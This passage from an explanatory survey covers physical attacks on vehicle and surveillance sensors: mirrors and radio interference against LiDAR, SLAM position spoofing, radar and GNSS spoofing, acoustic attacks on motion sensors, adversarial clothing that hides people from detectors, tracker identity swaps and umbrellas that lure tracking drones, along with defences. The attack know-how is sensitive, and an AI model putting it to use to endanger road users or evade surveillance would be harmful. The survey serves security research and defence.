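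Mirrors can also hide objects. The team put a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle they tested, and the software marked its position as free space. The mirror directed the pulses at the ground, so the sensor recorded what looked like ordinary road surface rather than a gap. The mirror is still a physical obstacle, though, and anyone nearby would probably notice it.

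A thermal camera helped in both cases. It showed the mirror as cooler than the road, and no heat difference where the LiDAR reported a car. This check would work less well when the mirror and the road are at similar temperatures. Images from an ordinary camera could also conflict with the LiDAR data, unless the attacker falsifies both sensors' data at once.

### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can interfere with a LiDAR sensor using radio waves, without imitating its laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, also from NDSS 2025, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial sensors and found several ways to do this.

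The receiving circuit is the most direct target. Weak interference slightly shifts the peak of the real echo, which changed measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. Strong interference overwhelms the circuit, so the echo disappears. Carefully timed interference could also inject more than 16,000 false points into one older sensor, the VLP-16, while earlier laser attacks on it injected fewer than 3,000.

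Interference can also make a LiDAR sensor stop reporting points by triggering its safety checks. The sensor monitors its temperature, voltage and motor speed, and may discard data or shut down if something seems wrong. When interference made a temperature reading of about 40°C jump between −200°C and 150°C, the sensor stopped reporting points. Points can disappear because the receiver is overwhelmed too, so the researchers gradually reduced the interference to tell the two causes apart. The points returned gradually if the receiver had been overwhelmed, but suddenly if a safety check had been triggered.

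Interfering with the part that measures motor speed had a more lasting effect. The VLP-16's reported speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions a minute, and the sensor switched itself off. It stayed off after the attack ended, until someone restarted it.

The team placed an antenna 30 centimetres from each sensor and found:

| Effect | Sensors affected | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Distance errors | 4 of 5 | One sensor seemed to have better protection for its receiver |
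| Missing points | 5 of 5 | Two older designs lost all their points, and three lost some |
| Shutdown | 2 of 5 | Newer models may handle serious faults better |

Four of the five sensors used random timing and three also used coded pulses, yet all of them lost points. Defences that check the light can't prevent a fault elsewhere in the electronics, so the sensor also needs shielding and safety checks that are harder to trigger falsely. The attack needs less precise aiming than a laser attack, but its range is shorter. The team could hide an object from 5 metres away, compared with 110 metres in the laser tests.

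### Errors in the vehicle's own position

Many self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with a map, or with earlier scans if it builds the map while driving, which is known as simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It looks for the rotation *R* and shift *s* that make the scan fit best:

minimise the sum over all points of ‖*Rp*ᵢ + *s* − *q*ᵢ‖²

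Here *p*ᵢ is a point in the new scan, and *q*ᵢ is the closest point on the map. The best *R* and *s* give the vehicle's direction and position.

Some LiDAR points matter much more than others for locating a vehicle. On a straight road between two long, smooth walls, the walls can be used to determine the vehicle's sideways position, but they look the same all along the road. If a single building at the end of the road provides most of the information about forward position, an attacker can disrupt that estimate by corrupting only the points on the building.

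SLAMSpoof looks for such places by calculating the direction in which the scan constrains the position least, identifying the points that provide most of that constraint, and checking whether they are close enough together for one laser to cover. In simulated removal attacks, the average position error was 14.1 metres for locations chosen this way and 1.1 metres for random locations.

Nagata and colleagues then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors and measured the position error in three localisation programs.

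| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The headline error of more than 4.2 metres in all three programs therefore applies only to removal. Even the smallest error in the table is far greater than the 0.29 metres that can take a car over the lane line on a local road. However, the team measured errors in the estimated position, not whether a car left its lane. The programs used only LiDAR, and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which made some parts of the route more vulnerable.

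The original attack worked poorly in places with many distinct features, such as city streets surrounded by buildings. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) addressed this by shaping the false wall so that all its points pushed the position estimate in a consistent direction, and by moving it between scans so that the errors accumulated. Matching software ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, which limits how fast the wall can move. The position error was largest when the wall's speed was just below this limit.

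In simulations on a university campus, D-SLAMSpoof caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. In a real indoor test, its success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. Each indoor rate comes from 100 runs that reused recorded data with different random starting conditions, not from 100 separate physical attacks. Two of the programs failed even though they combined LiDAR with an IMU, so adding a motion sensor isn't enough if the software keeps treating the LiDAR data as reliable.

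The team's countermeasure, ISD-SLAM, uses motion sensors as an independent check. It compares the direction and speed of travel calculated from the LiDAR with those from the IMU or wheel sensors, and combines the differences into one score:

*D* = *w*₁ × (direction error) + *w*₂ × (speed error)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much each error counts. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position and estimates its movement from the motion sensors alone. When the attack ends, the software restarts the LiDAR matching and joins the new path to the old one.

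In simulated attacks on two routes, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (precision), and it detected 97% of the attack-related errors (recall). It also prevented the sudden jumps in position. However, the team had to tune the weights in advance, which is difficult for an unfamiliar route. Motion sensors also drift, so a 2% error in speed becomes a 2-metre error after 100 metres. A long attack could therefore still leave the vehicle lost, and one that shifted the position slowly enough might never trigger the alarm.

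The team expects random timing and pulse fingerprinting to limit D-SLAMSpoof, because the attack must inject points at precise positions. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limitation by placing a moving mirror beside a vehicle's route, so that reflected objects seem to shift from one scan to the next. The attacker had to know the route but not the sensor or the localisation program. In real tests on the AT128, the position error reached 6.03 metres despite the sensor's fingerprinting.

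## Radar, ultrasonic, satellite positioning and motion sensors

Radar, ultrasonic sensors and GNSS receivers calculate distance from a signal's travel time, as LiDAR does. An IMU measures the vehicle's motion with moving parts inside a chip, so it needs no outside signal.

| Sensor | What it measures | What a false signal has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Frequency difference between the outgoing signal and its echo | The radar's frequency pattern, plus a speed that fits the object's changing distance |
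| Ultrasonic | Delay of a sound echo | The sensor's sound frequency, arriving before the real echo |
| GNSS | Arrival times of signals from several satellites | The code, timing and frequency of each satellite's signal at the antenna |
| IMU | Movement of tiny weights on springs | The frequency at which those weights vibrate most strongly |

### How radar measures distance and speed

Most car radars transmit a series of chirps, during which the radio frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two, called the beat frequency *f*, gives the distance *R*:

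*R* = *cf*/(2*S*)

Here *c* is the speed of light and *S* is the slope of the sweep, or how fast its frequency rises. With a slope of 20 MHz per microsecond, a beat frequency of 2 MHz means the echo took 0.1 microseconds to return. Radio waves travel 30 metres in that time, out and back, so the object is 15 metres away. An attacker can therefore make the object appear 15 metres farther away by lowering the echo's frequency by 2 MHz, or 15 metres closer by raising it by the same amount.

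If the object is moving, its echo also arrives at a slightly different point in the wave cycle from one chirp to the next, and the radar uses this shift to calculate the object's speed. Comparing the echo at several antennas gives the direction from the radar to the object.

The radar then has to separate objects from background noise. A common method compares the signal strength at each combination of distance and speed with the average of its neighbours, and reports an object only where the signal is well above that average. The threshold for detection rises with the surrounding clutter, which reduces false alarms but also helps an attacker hide objects.

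### False, hidden and displaced objects

The simplest way to create a false object is to transmit a copy of the radar's chirp after a suitable delay. *BlueFMCW* (2020) explains that a copy with the same slope produces a steady beat frequency, just as a real echo does. Two cars with the same model of radar could do this to each other by accident.

The copied radar signal needs precise timing, since an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false object by 3 metres. The false object's speed must also match its change in distance, so an object approaching at 10 metres per second should be 1 metre closer after a tenth of a second. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, controlled distance and speed together and made a radar report a phantom vehicle braking hard or accelerating. However, a 15-metre cable connected the attacking radio to the victim radar, which avoided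 much of the difficulty of a wireless attack. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) later demonstrated wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars without synchronising the attacker with the victim.

A real attacker may not know the radar's settings. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimates these settings from six received frames, each a burst of chirps, and predicts when the next one will start. It can then add false objects, hide real ones, or do both at once so that an object seems to move.

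To hide an object, the system transmits chirps with a slope very close to the radar's own, which spreads clutter around the object. Suppose the radar reports anything more than 10 times as strong as its surroundings. Against a background of 1, the threshold is 10, so the radar reports an object with a strength of 30. If the attack adds 5 units everywhere, the background rises to 6 and the threshold to 60, but the object reaches only 35, so the radar discards its echo.

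In a roadside test, the attacker was 15 metres from a stationary radar while a car drove away from the radar at about 9 metres per second. The attack started when the car was 50 metres away, and the car immediately disappeared from the radar's output. In another run, the radar showed the departing car coming back. The team repeated this with the attacking equipment in the boot of a moving car, and the radar in the car behind showed the car in front approaching when it was pulling away.

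These tests used a radio prototype at 1.5 GHz, whereas modern car radars operate at 76 to 81 GHz. The team also processed the victim radar's data after recording it, so the tests did not show how a car would react. A full-scale version would need much more expensive hardware. An attacker might be able to listen to the victim's signal more cheaply, though, since *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) explores using an off-the-shelf radar to identify and follow an unknown signal.

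### Sending back the radar's own signal

In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues avoided the timing problem by building a device that receives the radar's signal, changes its frequency and sends it straight back. The frequency change determines the false distance, but it also affects the apparent speed. They separated the two by using large changes to set the distance and very small ones to adjust the speed. They also strengthened the signal for closer false positions, because a nearby object normally produces a stronger echo.

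The device worked at distances of over 100 metres in tests on a commercial 24 GHz radar mounted on a moving car. The median error in the false distance was 1.8%, or about half a metre at 30 metres. The paper reports this as a success rate of 98.23%, but that figure measures how close the false distance was to the intended one, not how often a car would react.

The false object always appears in the direction of the device, so an attacker in the next lane couldn't easily place one in front of the victim. Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, addressed this limitation in a simulator by placing false objects at chosen angles. Their average angular error was 2.67 degrees, or about 1.4 metres sideways at 30 metres, which is small enough to put the object in the intended lane in many cases.

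| Attack | Test | Accuracy of the false object |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | Simulation | 90% within 1.09 m of the intended distance |
| Hunt and colleagues | Radio prototype at 1.5 GHz | 90% within 9.67 m |
| Vennam and colleagues | Commercial 24 GHz radar on a moving car | Median error of 1.8% |
| Xiao, Zhou and Yan | Simulation | Average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67° |

The prototype's error was large mostly because its radar could not distinguish objects less than about 6 metres apart. None of these results comes from a commercial 77 GHz radar in traffic, so they are stronger evidence that the attack works in principle than of how accurate it would be against a current car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, add that an attacker's signal weakens with distance and that convincingly faking an object's movement requires an unbroken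 sequence of false signals.

### Tags and programmable surfaces

Some attacks can fool radar without transmitting a signal. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them strongly or change their polarisation, the direction in which the waves oscillate. An attacker could disguise a tag as a sticker or a roadside sign. *MetaWave* reports success rates of up to 97% for falsifying distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed in tests that included 20 real environments.

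A rough calculation shows what an absorbing tag could do. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. If a covering absorbed 99% of the power, the distance at which the radar could detect the object would fall to:

0.01^(1/4) ≈ 0.32 of the original distance

A radar that normally detected a car at 150 metres would then detect it at about 47 metres. That leaves room to stop from 50 km/h but probably not from 100 km/h. Covering every reflective part of a car would be difficult. The absorber that Chen and colleagues used is also rated for 18 to 40 GHz, which includes the 24 GHz band used by older car radars but not the newer band.

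Hunt and colleagues point out that passive patches can't change the false position during an attack and need a separate design for each radar and scene. Defenders can use these limits to detect the patches. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) recommends testing whether an object stays consistent over time, from different viewpoints and at different frequencies. A tag that looks like a car from one angle may not look like one after the victim has driven 20 metres.

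Programmable surfaces are more flexible. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used one against indoor systems that detect people from changes in Wi-Fi signals. The surface has many small reflectors that switch between two states, and a neural network predicts how each combination will affect the signal. The attacker can then reproduce the recorded signal of a real event, such as someone walking, in an empty room.

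In one version, the attacker had an eavesdropping antenna but no access to the victim's measurements. A model trained only on genuine recordings labelled the false activity as the attacker intended in 58% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker must first get the surface into the room, and the method assumes that nobody moves there during the attack. Unlike an adversarial example, the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the model, because even a perfect model would raise a false alarm if the surface reproduced a real intruder's signal closely enough.

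### Randomised sweeps

A radar can make its signal harder to copy by changing the starting frequency of each chirp. The radar compares each echo with the chirp it sent, so real echoes still match, but a copy the attacker prepared in advance doesn't.

The benefit of randomly changing a radar's frequency depends on how often it changes. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) models a radar that fails only when interference affects too many of a frame's chirps. Suppose a frame has 256 chirps, the radar fails if interference hits 100 of them, and each randomly chosen frequency has a 20% chance of clashing with another radar. If the frequency changes once per frame, the radar loses about one frame in five. If it changes with every chirp, interference hits an average of about 51 chirps per frame, and the radar almost never fails.

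This calculation covers chance interference from other radars, and a deliberate attacker may do better. Random hopping also needs spare bandwidth, so it doesn't help if every chirp already covers the whole available band. *Mitigating Cybersecurity Attacks on Automotive Radar Systems* (Kahlert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a random modulation method specifically against deliberate interference, but evaluates it only in simulation.

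Hopping doesn't stop the device that Vennam and colleagues built, because the device returns whatever the radar sends, including any random changes. Changing the slope with every chirp makes the false object jump around, unless the attacker can measure each new slope in time, because the distance that a given frequency change moves the object depends on the slope. A 2 MHz change moves it by 30 metres at a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond, by 15 metres at 20 MHz per microsecond, and by 10 metres at 30 MHz per microsecond. This defence requires considerably more complex processing in the radar.

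As with LiDAR, randomisation is less useful against removal attacks. When Hunt and colleagues varied the start time of each frame by about a microsecond, equivalent to 150 metres, the attacker could no longer place false objects accurately. The attacker's system then detected the randomisation and switched to spreading clutter across about 1,000 metres, which still hid the target. According to the team, no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported such randomisation in 2023.

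### Ultrasonic parking sensors

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo from an obstacle 2 metres away takes nearly 12 milliseconds to return to an ultrasonic sensor. A timing error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by only 17 centimetres, which makes precise spoofing much easier than with LiDAR or radar.

If the sensor uses the first strong echo it receives, a false echo works only if it arrives before the real one, which makes the obstacle seem closer. An attacker can try to hide the obstacle by covering it with sound-absorbing material or by jamming the sensor with continuous ultrasound, which Xiao and colleagues also mention. The effect of jamming depends on how the car interprets an unreadable signal, and stopping is safer than assuming the path is clear.

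An ultrasonic sensor can vary its pulses and reject echoes that don't match, or listen briefly without sending a pulse to check for outside ultrasound. Neither method detects sound-absorbing material, so the car needs a camera or another sensor for that. The short range of ultrasonic sensors and the low speed at which cars park also limit the danger.

### Satellite positioning

For each satellite *i*, a GNSS receiver converts the signal's travel time into a distance *ρ*ᵢ:

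*ρ*ᵢ = ‖*x* − *s*ᵢ‖ + *cb*

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ is the satellite's position and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of *x* and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal's arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 3 metres.

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can easily jam them. Spoofing them requires more care. Each satellite repeats a code, and the receiver shifts its own copy of the code until the two match. Civilian codes are usually public, so an attacker can generate them too.

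In a gradual takeover, the attacker first aligns the forged signals with the real ones at the receiver's antenna. The attacker then strengthens the forged signals until the receiver follows them, and slowly changes their timing. The calculated position drifts away from the true one without a sudden jump or loss of signal. A cruder attacker can jam the receiver first and then let it lock on to forged signals, but the interruption is easier to detect.

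The attacker has to know where the antenna is to line up the signals and choose the error. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a position estimate that is a tenth of a second old is 2 metres out. Timing errors in the attacker's equipment add to this. The attack is therefore usually accurate only to within metres, which is enough to mislead a navigation system but makes it hard to steer a car into a particular lane. Whether the error affects the car at all depends on how the car combines GNSS with other sensors.

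Some attacks need greater precision. A LiDAR sensor moves with the car while it scans, so software uses the car's motion to correct the positions of the points. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which false GNSS data distorts this correction and therefore the point cloud. They classify it as requiring precise and reliable control over the error, which is difficult when the attacker has a poor estimate of the car's position.

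Signal authentication lets the receiver check who produced the satellite data. Satellites in Galileo, the European system, send a cryptographic tag with their data and later reveal the key needed to check it. An attacker can't forge a valid tag before the key is public, and the receiver rejects tags that arrive too late. This protects the data, but not necessarily the arrival time on which the position depends. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a very short delay could still cause a position error, because the tags remain valid. Preventing this requires unpredictable features in the ranging signal or an independent check.

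Multiple antennas provide such a check by comparing the directions of the signals. For two antennas a distance *D* apart, the same signal arrives with a phase difference of:

*φ* = 360° × *D* cos *θ*/*λ*

*θ* is the angle between the incoming signal and the line joining the antennas, and *λ* is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, satellites at angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees produce phase differences of about 156, 90 and 0 degrees. Forged signals from a single transmitter all produce the same phase difference, whichever satellites they imitate. An attacker could use several transmitters in different places, but would have to coordinate them. Reflections from buildings can disturb the comparison, and extra antennas add to the cost of the car.

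### Motion sensors

An accelerometer contains a tiny weight on springs that moves when the vehicle accelerates. A gyroscope keeps a similar weight vibrating and measures how rotation changes its movement. Each weight responds much more strongly to pushes at its natural frequency. If this resonance amplifies movement 100 times, sound at that frequency moves the weight 100 times as far as a constant push of the same strength.

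The attacker therefore needs to know the sensor's resonant frequency, for example from testing an identical sensor. Mounting a sensor on a circuit board can add resonances, so tests on a loose chip may not predict how it behaves in a car. Xiao and colleagues note that these attacks are short-range and usually need a bulky amplifier, but suggest that attackers might eventually use a device's own speakers or motors to produce the sound. Radio interference rarely affects these sensors directly because their internal parts are too small to act as good antennas at ordinary radio frequencies.

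Aliasing or saturation can turn the false vibration into a constant error, which grows as the vehicle adds up the readings to calculate its speed and position. For constant errors *a* in acceleration and *r* in turning rate, the approximate position errors after time *t* are:

forward: ½*at*²

sideways: ½*vrt*²

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, and *r* is in radians per second. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared causes a forward error of 5 metres after 10 seconds and 180 metres after a minute. At 20 metres per second, a turning-rate error of 0.1 degrees per second causes a sideways error of about 1.7 metres after 10 seconds, which could put the estimated position in the next lane. But a turning-rate error that swings between plus and minus 100 degrees per second 50 times a second never causes a heading error of more than about 0.6 degrees.

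A car normally corrects this drift with GNSS, LiDAR or wheel sensors. The drift is most dangerous when those are unavailable, for instance when an attacker jams GNSS in a tunnel-like street with few landmarks.

Sound-absorbing packaging reduces the vibration, and better filters remove more of it before the sensor takes a reading. A vehicle can also detect the attack by comparing two motion sensors with different resonant frequencies. A tone that strongly disturbs one will have much less effect on the other, so their readings will disagree. Two identical sensors are less useful because the same tone may disturb both. With three different sensors, the vehicle can often identify the faulty one and ignore it. An attacker could play several tones at once, but would have to make all the sensors report the same false motion.

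## Surveillance: hiding people, breaking tracks and raising false alarms

A car drives past a patch in seconds, but a surveillance camera may have the same person in view for minutes. That person can carry the attack on clothing, a phone or an umbrella, which gives the attacker more control over what the camera captures. However, the attack also has to keep working for longer.

### Hiding a person from the detector

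Early patches for hiding people from a detector were flat and worked mainly from the front. Clothing can cover the body from every side, but it folds as the wearer walks, which distorts the pattern.

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore simulated the cloth as well as the camera. Their software dressed a virtual figure in a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, and rendered a whole walk from many angles. It then adjusted the pattern to minimise a weighted sum of the detector's confidence scores:

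minimise the sum over all frames of *w*ₜ*L*ₜ, with *w*ₜ proportional to *e*^(2*L*ₜ)

*L*ₜ is the detector's confidence in frame *t*. A frame with a score of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with a score of 0.1, so the software gives the most weight to the frames where the wearer is easiest to detect.

The team printed the outfit and filmed it in 48 short clips, indoors and outdoors. The detector, YOLOv3, missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames. Without the patterned hat, the figure fell to 61.7%, probably because detectors rely heavily on the head. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, but the clothing also hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84.1% of frames. It hid the wearer from Deformable DETR, which has a different architecture, in only 62.8%.

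*AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% at most viewing angles for clothing that resembles military camouflage. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in the same test, so the result depends on the optimised pattern, not just a busy print.

Printed colours barely show up in thermal images, because differently coloured areas of a shirt have much the same temperature. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with insulating patches inside, which appear as dark squares. The clothing hid people from YOLOv9 with a success rate of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors.

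### Clothing for visible and thermal cameras

Clothing that can defeat a system with both visible-light and thermal cameras needs the right colours and the right heat pattern. These requirements can conflict; for example, a film that changes the heat pattern may also cover the printed colours.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, avoided this by giving each spot on the clothing only one job. It is either printed fabric, which can have any colour but shows body heat, or reflective film, which looks cold but has a fixed colour. Each spot *i* therefore has the appearance:

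*X*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × (chosen colour, body heat) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × (film colour, film heat)

Here *p*ᵢ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The optimisation can change colours gradually, but each spot must be either fabric or film. At each step, the software fixed the material at randomly selected spots and adjusted their colours, and it adjusted the material at the other spots. In simulation, the resulting design hid the wearer at least 98.8% of the time from every detector it was optimised against. Without the alternating method, the success rate was between 46% and 88%.

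The clothing worked less well on real people. Five volunteers took part in 116 videos, and the average success rate was 71.0%. Detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes 9% to 20% of the time, so the pattern doesn't account for every miss.

The attack's success rates against separate visible and thermal detectors were 61.2% and 64.4%. If an alarm needs only one of the two to detect the wearer, the attack has to fool both at once. If their misses were independent, this would happen in about 39% of image pairs (0.612 × 0.644). The misses are probably correlated, though, because distance and viewing angle affect both cameras.

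*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heater. The heat makes the black dye transparent, revealing a printed pattern, and also creates a pattern visible to a thermal camera. The change takes up to 50 seconds, so the wearer has to switch on the heater in advance.

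| Study | Camera | Distance | People | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Visible, 2.5–3 m high | 3 m at the start | Not stated | 86.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | iPhone 13 Pro and FLIR T560 thermal camera | 2–15 m | 5 | 71.0% on average |
| Long and colleagues | DJI Matrice 4T, visible and thermal | Up to 30 m | Not stated | Above 80% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence was below 0.6, while Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3. A person detected with a confidence of 0.5 would count as hidden only in the first study. Long and colleagues' figure is the least certain, because they give no breakdown by location or distance. In their digital tests on one set of visible-light photographs, the pattern succeeded only 38% to 54% of the time.

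All three teams recorded video and ran publicly available detectors on it. The results are good evidence that the clothing can mislead this type of model, but they don't show how a commercial surveillance product would respond.

### Distance, camera angle and attention

Beyond 30 metres, the T-shirt's pattern became too small and blurred to work against visible-light detectors, although it still worked against thermal ones. The T-shirt also worked only within a viewing angle of about 35 degrees.

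Older clothing designs were more sensitive to camera height. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a 2023 design called AdvCaT hid the wearer in 58% of frames when the camera pointed down at 70 degrees but only 21% at 40 degrees. The test favoured the team's own design, which they had optimised for this range of angles. However, *AdvTiles* also found that AdvCaT's success varied widely with viewing direction when people wore it.

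Dela Cruz and colleagues add that a result from one camera is weak evidence about another, because cameras process images differently. An attacker who has tested a shirt with a phone camera may not know how it will appear on the camera above a shop door.

Clothing that hides someone from a detector may make them more noticeable to people, because bright patterns attract attention. Long and colleagues made their pattern switchable for this reason. Even with an inconspicuous pattern, the wearer still appears in the video, so a guard watching the screen can see them and investigators can search the recording later. The attack is most useful where nobody looks at the video unless the software raises an alert.

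### Why one missed frame matters little

Suppose an alarm sounds when the detector finds a person in at least 3 of 10 frames, and the attack hides the person in 90% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 detections in a window of 10 are 34.9%, 38.7% and 19.4%. The chance of an alarm is what remains:

1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.070

A 7% chance per window sounds good for the attacker. But at 10 frames a second, a minute contains 60 separate windows, and the chance of at least one alarm is:

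1 − (1 − 0.07)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99

Small improvements in the attack make a large difference here.

| Frames in which the person is hidden | Chance of an alarm per window | Chance of an alarm in 60 windows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0% | 99% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 98% | 0.09% | 5% |

Trackers also tolerate missed detections. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a hiding attack had to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect a tracker. None of the clothing described above averaged a 98% success rate on real people.

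Misses in successive frames are correlated, though, because a pattern that works from one angle usually keeps working until the wearer turns. Each clip by Zhou and colleagues had about 180 frames. If misses were independent, at a rate of 86.2% per frame, the chance of hiding the wearer for a whole clip would be 0.862¹⁸⁰, or practically zero. The clothing hid the wearer throughout 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%).

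Correlation between frames can help the attacker or the defender. If an attack hides someone in every frame on nine visits out of ten and fails completely on the tenth, it still hides them in 90% of frames overall, but the chance of an alarm on any one visit is 10% instead of 99%. If the pattern instead fails whenever the wearer turns sideways, even a half-second turn produces five detections in a row and sets off the alarm.

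A per-frame average can mask large differences in how often a wearer stays hidden for a whole clip. In the same study, when Zhou and colleagues optimised the pattern for single frames instead of whole walks, the share of hidden frames fell from 86.2% to 71.3%, but the number of clips in which the wearer stayed hidden throughout fell from 19 to 2. The clips lasted only about three seconds, so the results are weak evidence of whether a wearer could evade a camera for several minutes.

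### Moving an identity to another person

A tracker can detect everyone correctly and still confuse their identities. Many trackers predict where each person will be in the next frame, then match the predictions to the new detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. For an attacker *a* and a bystander *b*, the identities swap if:

*d*(*a*, *T*_b) + *d*(*b*, *T*_a) < *d*(*a*, *T*_a) + *d*(*b*, *T*_b)

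*T*_a and *T*_b are the predicted positions for the two existing identities, and *d* measures how poorly a detection fits a prediction. Real trackers usually compare overlapping boxes, but this example uses distances along a path for simplicity. Suppose an attacker hurries up behind a bystander and suddenly slows down. The tracker predicted the attacker at 5.0 metres and the bystander at 4.8, but they are at 4.7 and 4.9. The correct match has a total error of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 metres, while the swapped match has a total error of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres. The tracker therefore chooses the swapped match and assigns the attacker's identity to the bystander.

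Wang and colleagues calculated such movements in a simulator. When the attacker had full knowledge of a simple tracker called SORT, the attack succeeded in every run. The same movements also made five other trackers swap identities in 74% to 93% of surveillance runs.

People can't follow a calculated path exactly, so the team reduced it to two simple ways of changing speed near the target. They filmed 40 attempts at each from a rooftop and compared the results with crossings with no attack.

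| Tracker | Similar clothes: attack | Similar clothes: no attack | Different clothes: attack | Different clothes: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% | 8% | 32.5% | 6% |
| ByteTrack | 40% | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% | 6% | 32.5% | 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% | 14% | 22.5% | 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three trackers compare people's appearance as well as their movement. Comparing appearance helped Deep OC-SORT when the clothes differed, but it doesn't explain why StrongSORT resisted the attack even when the clothes were similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that StrongSORT's more flexible motion prediction may be responsible. All six trackers predate 2025, and the team tested them on recorded video, not in a deployed surveillance system.

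This attack needs no patch, so a patch detector can't catch it. Its effect is also more specific than hiding, since guards could end up following a bystander while the suspect continues under a new identity. But the attack is unreliable, and repeatedly rushing up to strangers may attract attention.

Attackers can also corrupt identities by creating false tracks. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that erases a person's real box and surrounds the person with several false ones. The tracker starts new identities for the false boxes and assigns one of them to the person when the real detection returns. The attack worked only on digitally altered video and failed against advanced trackers that also compared appearance.

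### Drawing a tracking drone closer

Camera-guided drones can follow a chosen person automatically, and police as well as hobbyists use them. The tracker keeps a box around the person, and the drone maintains its distance by keeping the box the same size. An object of height *s* at distance *d* has a height in the image of:

*p* = *fs*/*d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If the tracker switches from the whole person to a smaller pattern of height *s′*, the box shrinks as if the person had moved away. The drone then flies forward until the box returns to its original size, at the distance:

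*d′* = *d* × *s′*/*s*

For example, a drone following a 1.7-metre person from 12 metres away would approach to about 2.8 metres if its tracker locked on to a pattern 0.4 metres high.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed such patterns on umbrellas. They designed some so that the tracker would lock on to ever smaller parts of the pattern as the drone approached. In tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, these patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the simpler ones never did. For safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the tracker's box reached its original size. The team also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, but this is less impressive because some runs started closer than that.

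The tests on commercial drones are more informative, because the drones flew themselves and the team didn't know how the drones' trackers worked. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed or came within crashing distance in six flights |
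| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed or came within crashing distance in eight flights |

In a separate demonstration, the team captured the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net once it came close enough. Ten flights are too few to estimate success rates precisely, since six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. Only one of the printed umbrellas, a simpler design with a shape resembling a small standing person, worked on the commercial drones. Still, the experiments provide stronger evidence of a practical attack than most clothing studies do, because they cover the whole system, including the drone's movement.

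An umbrella is also easier to explain than strangely patterned clothing. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 78.6% did not find it abnormal to use one on a dry day, and only 5.9% found the FlyTrap pattern suspicious. The respondents were members of the public looking at pictures, so a trained drone operator might be more alert.

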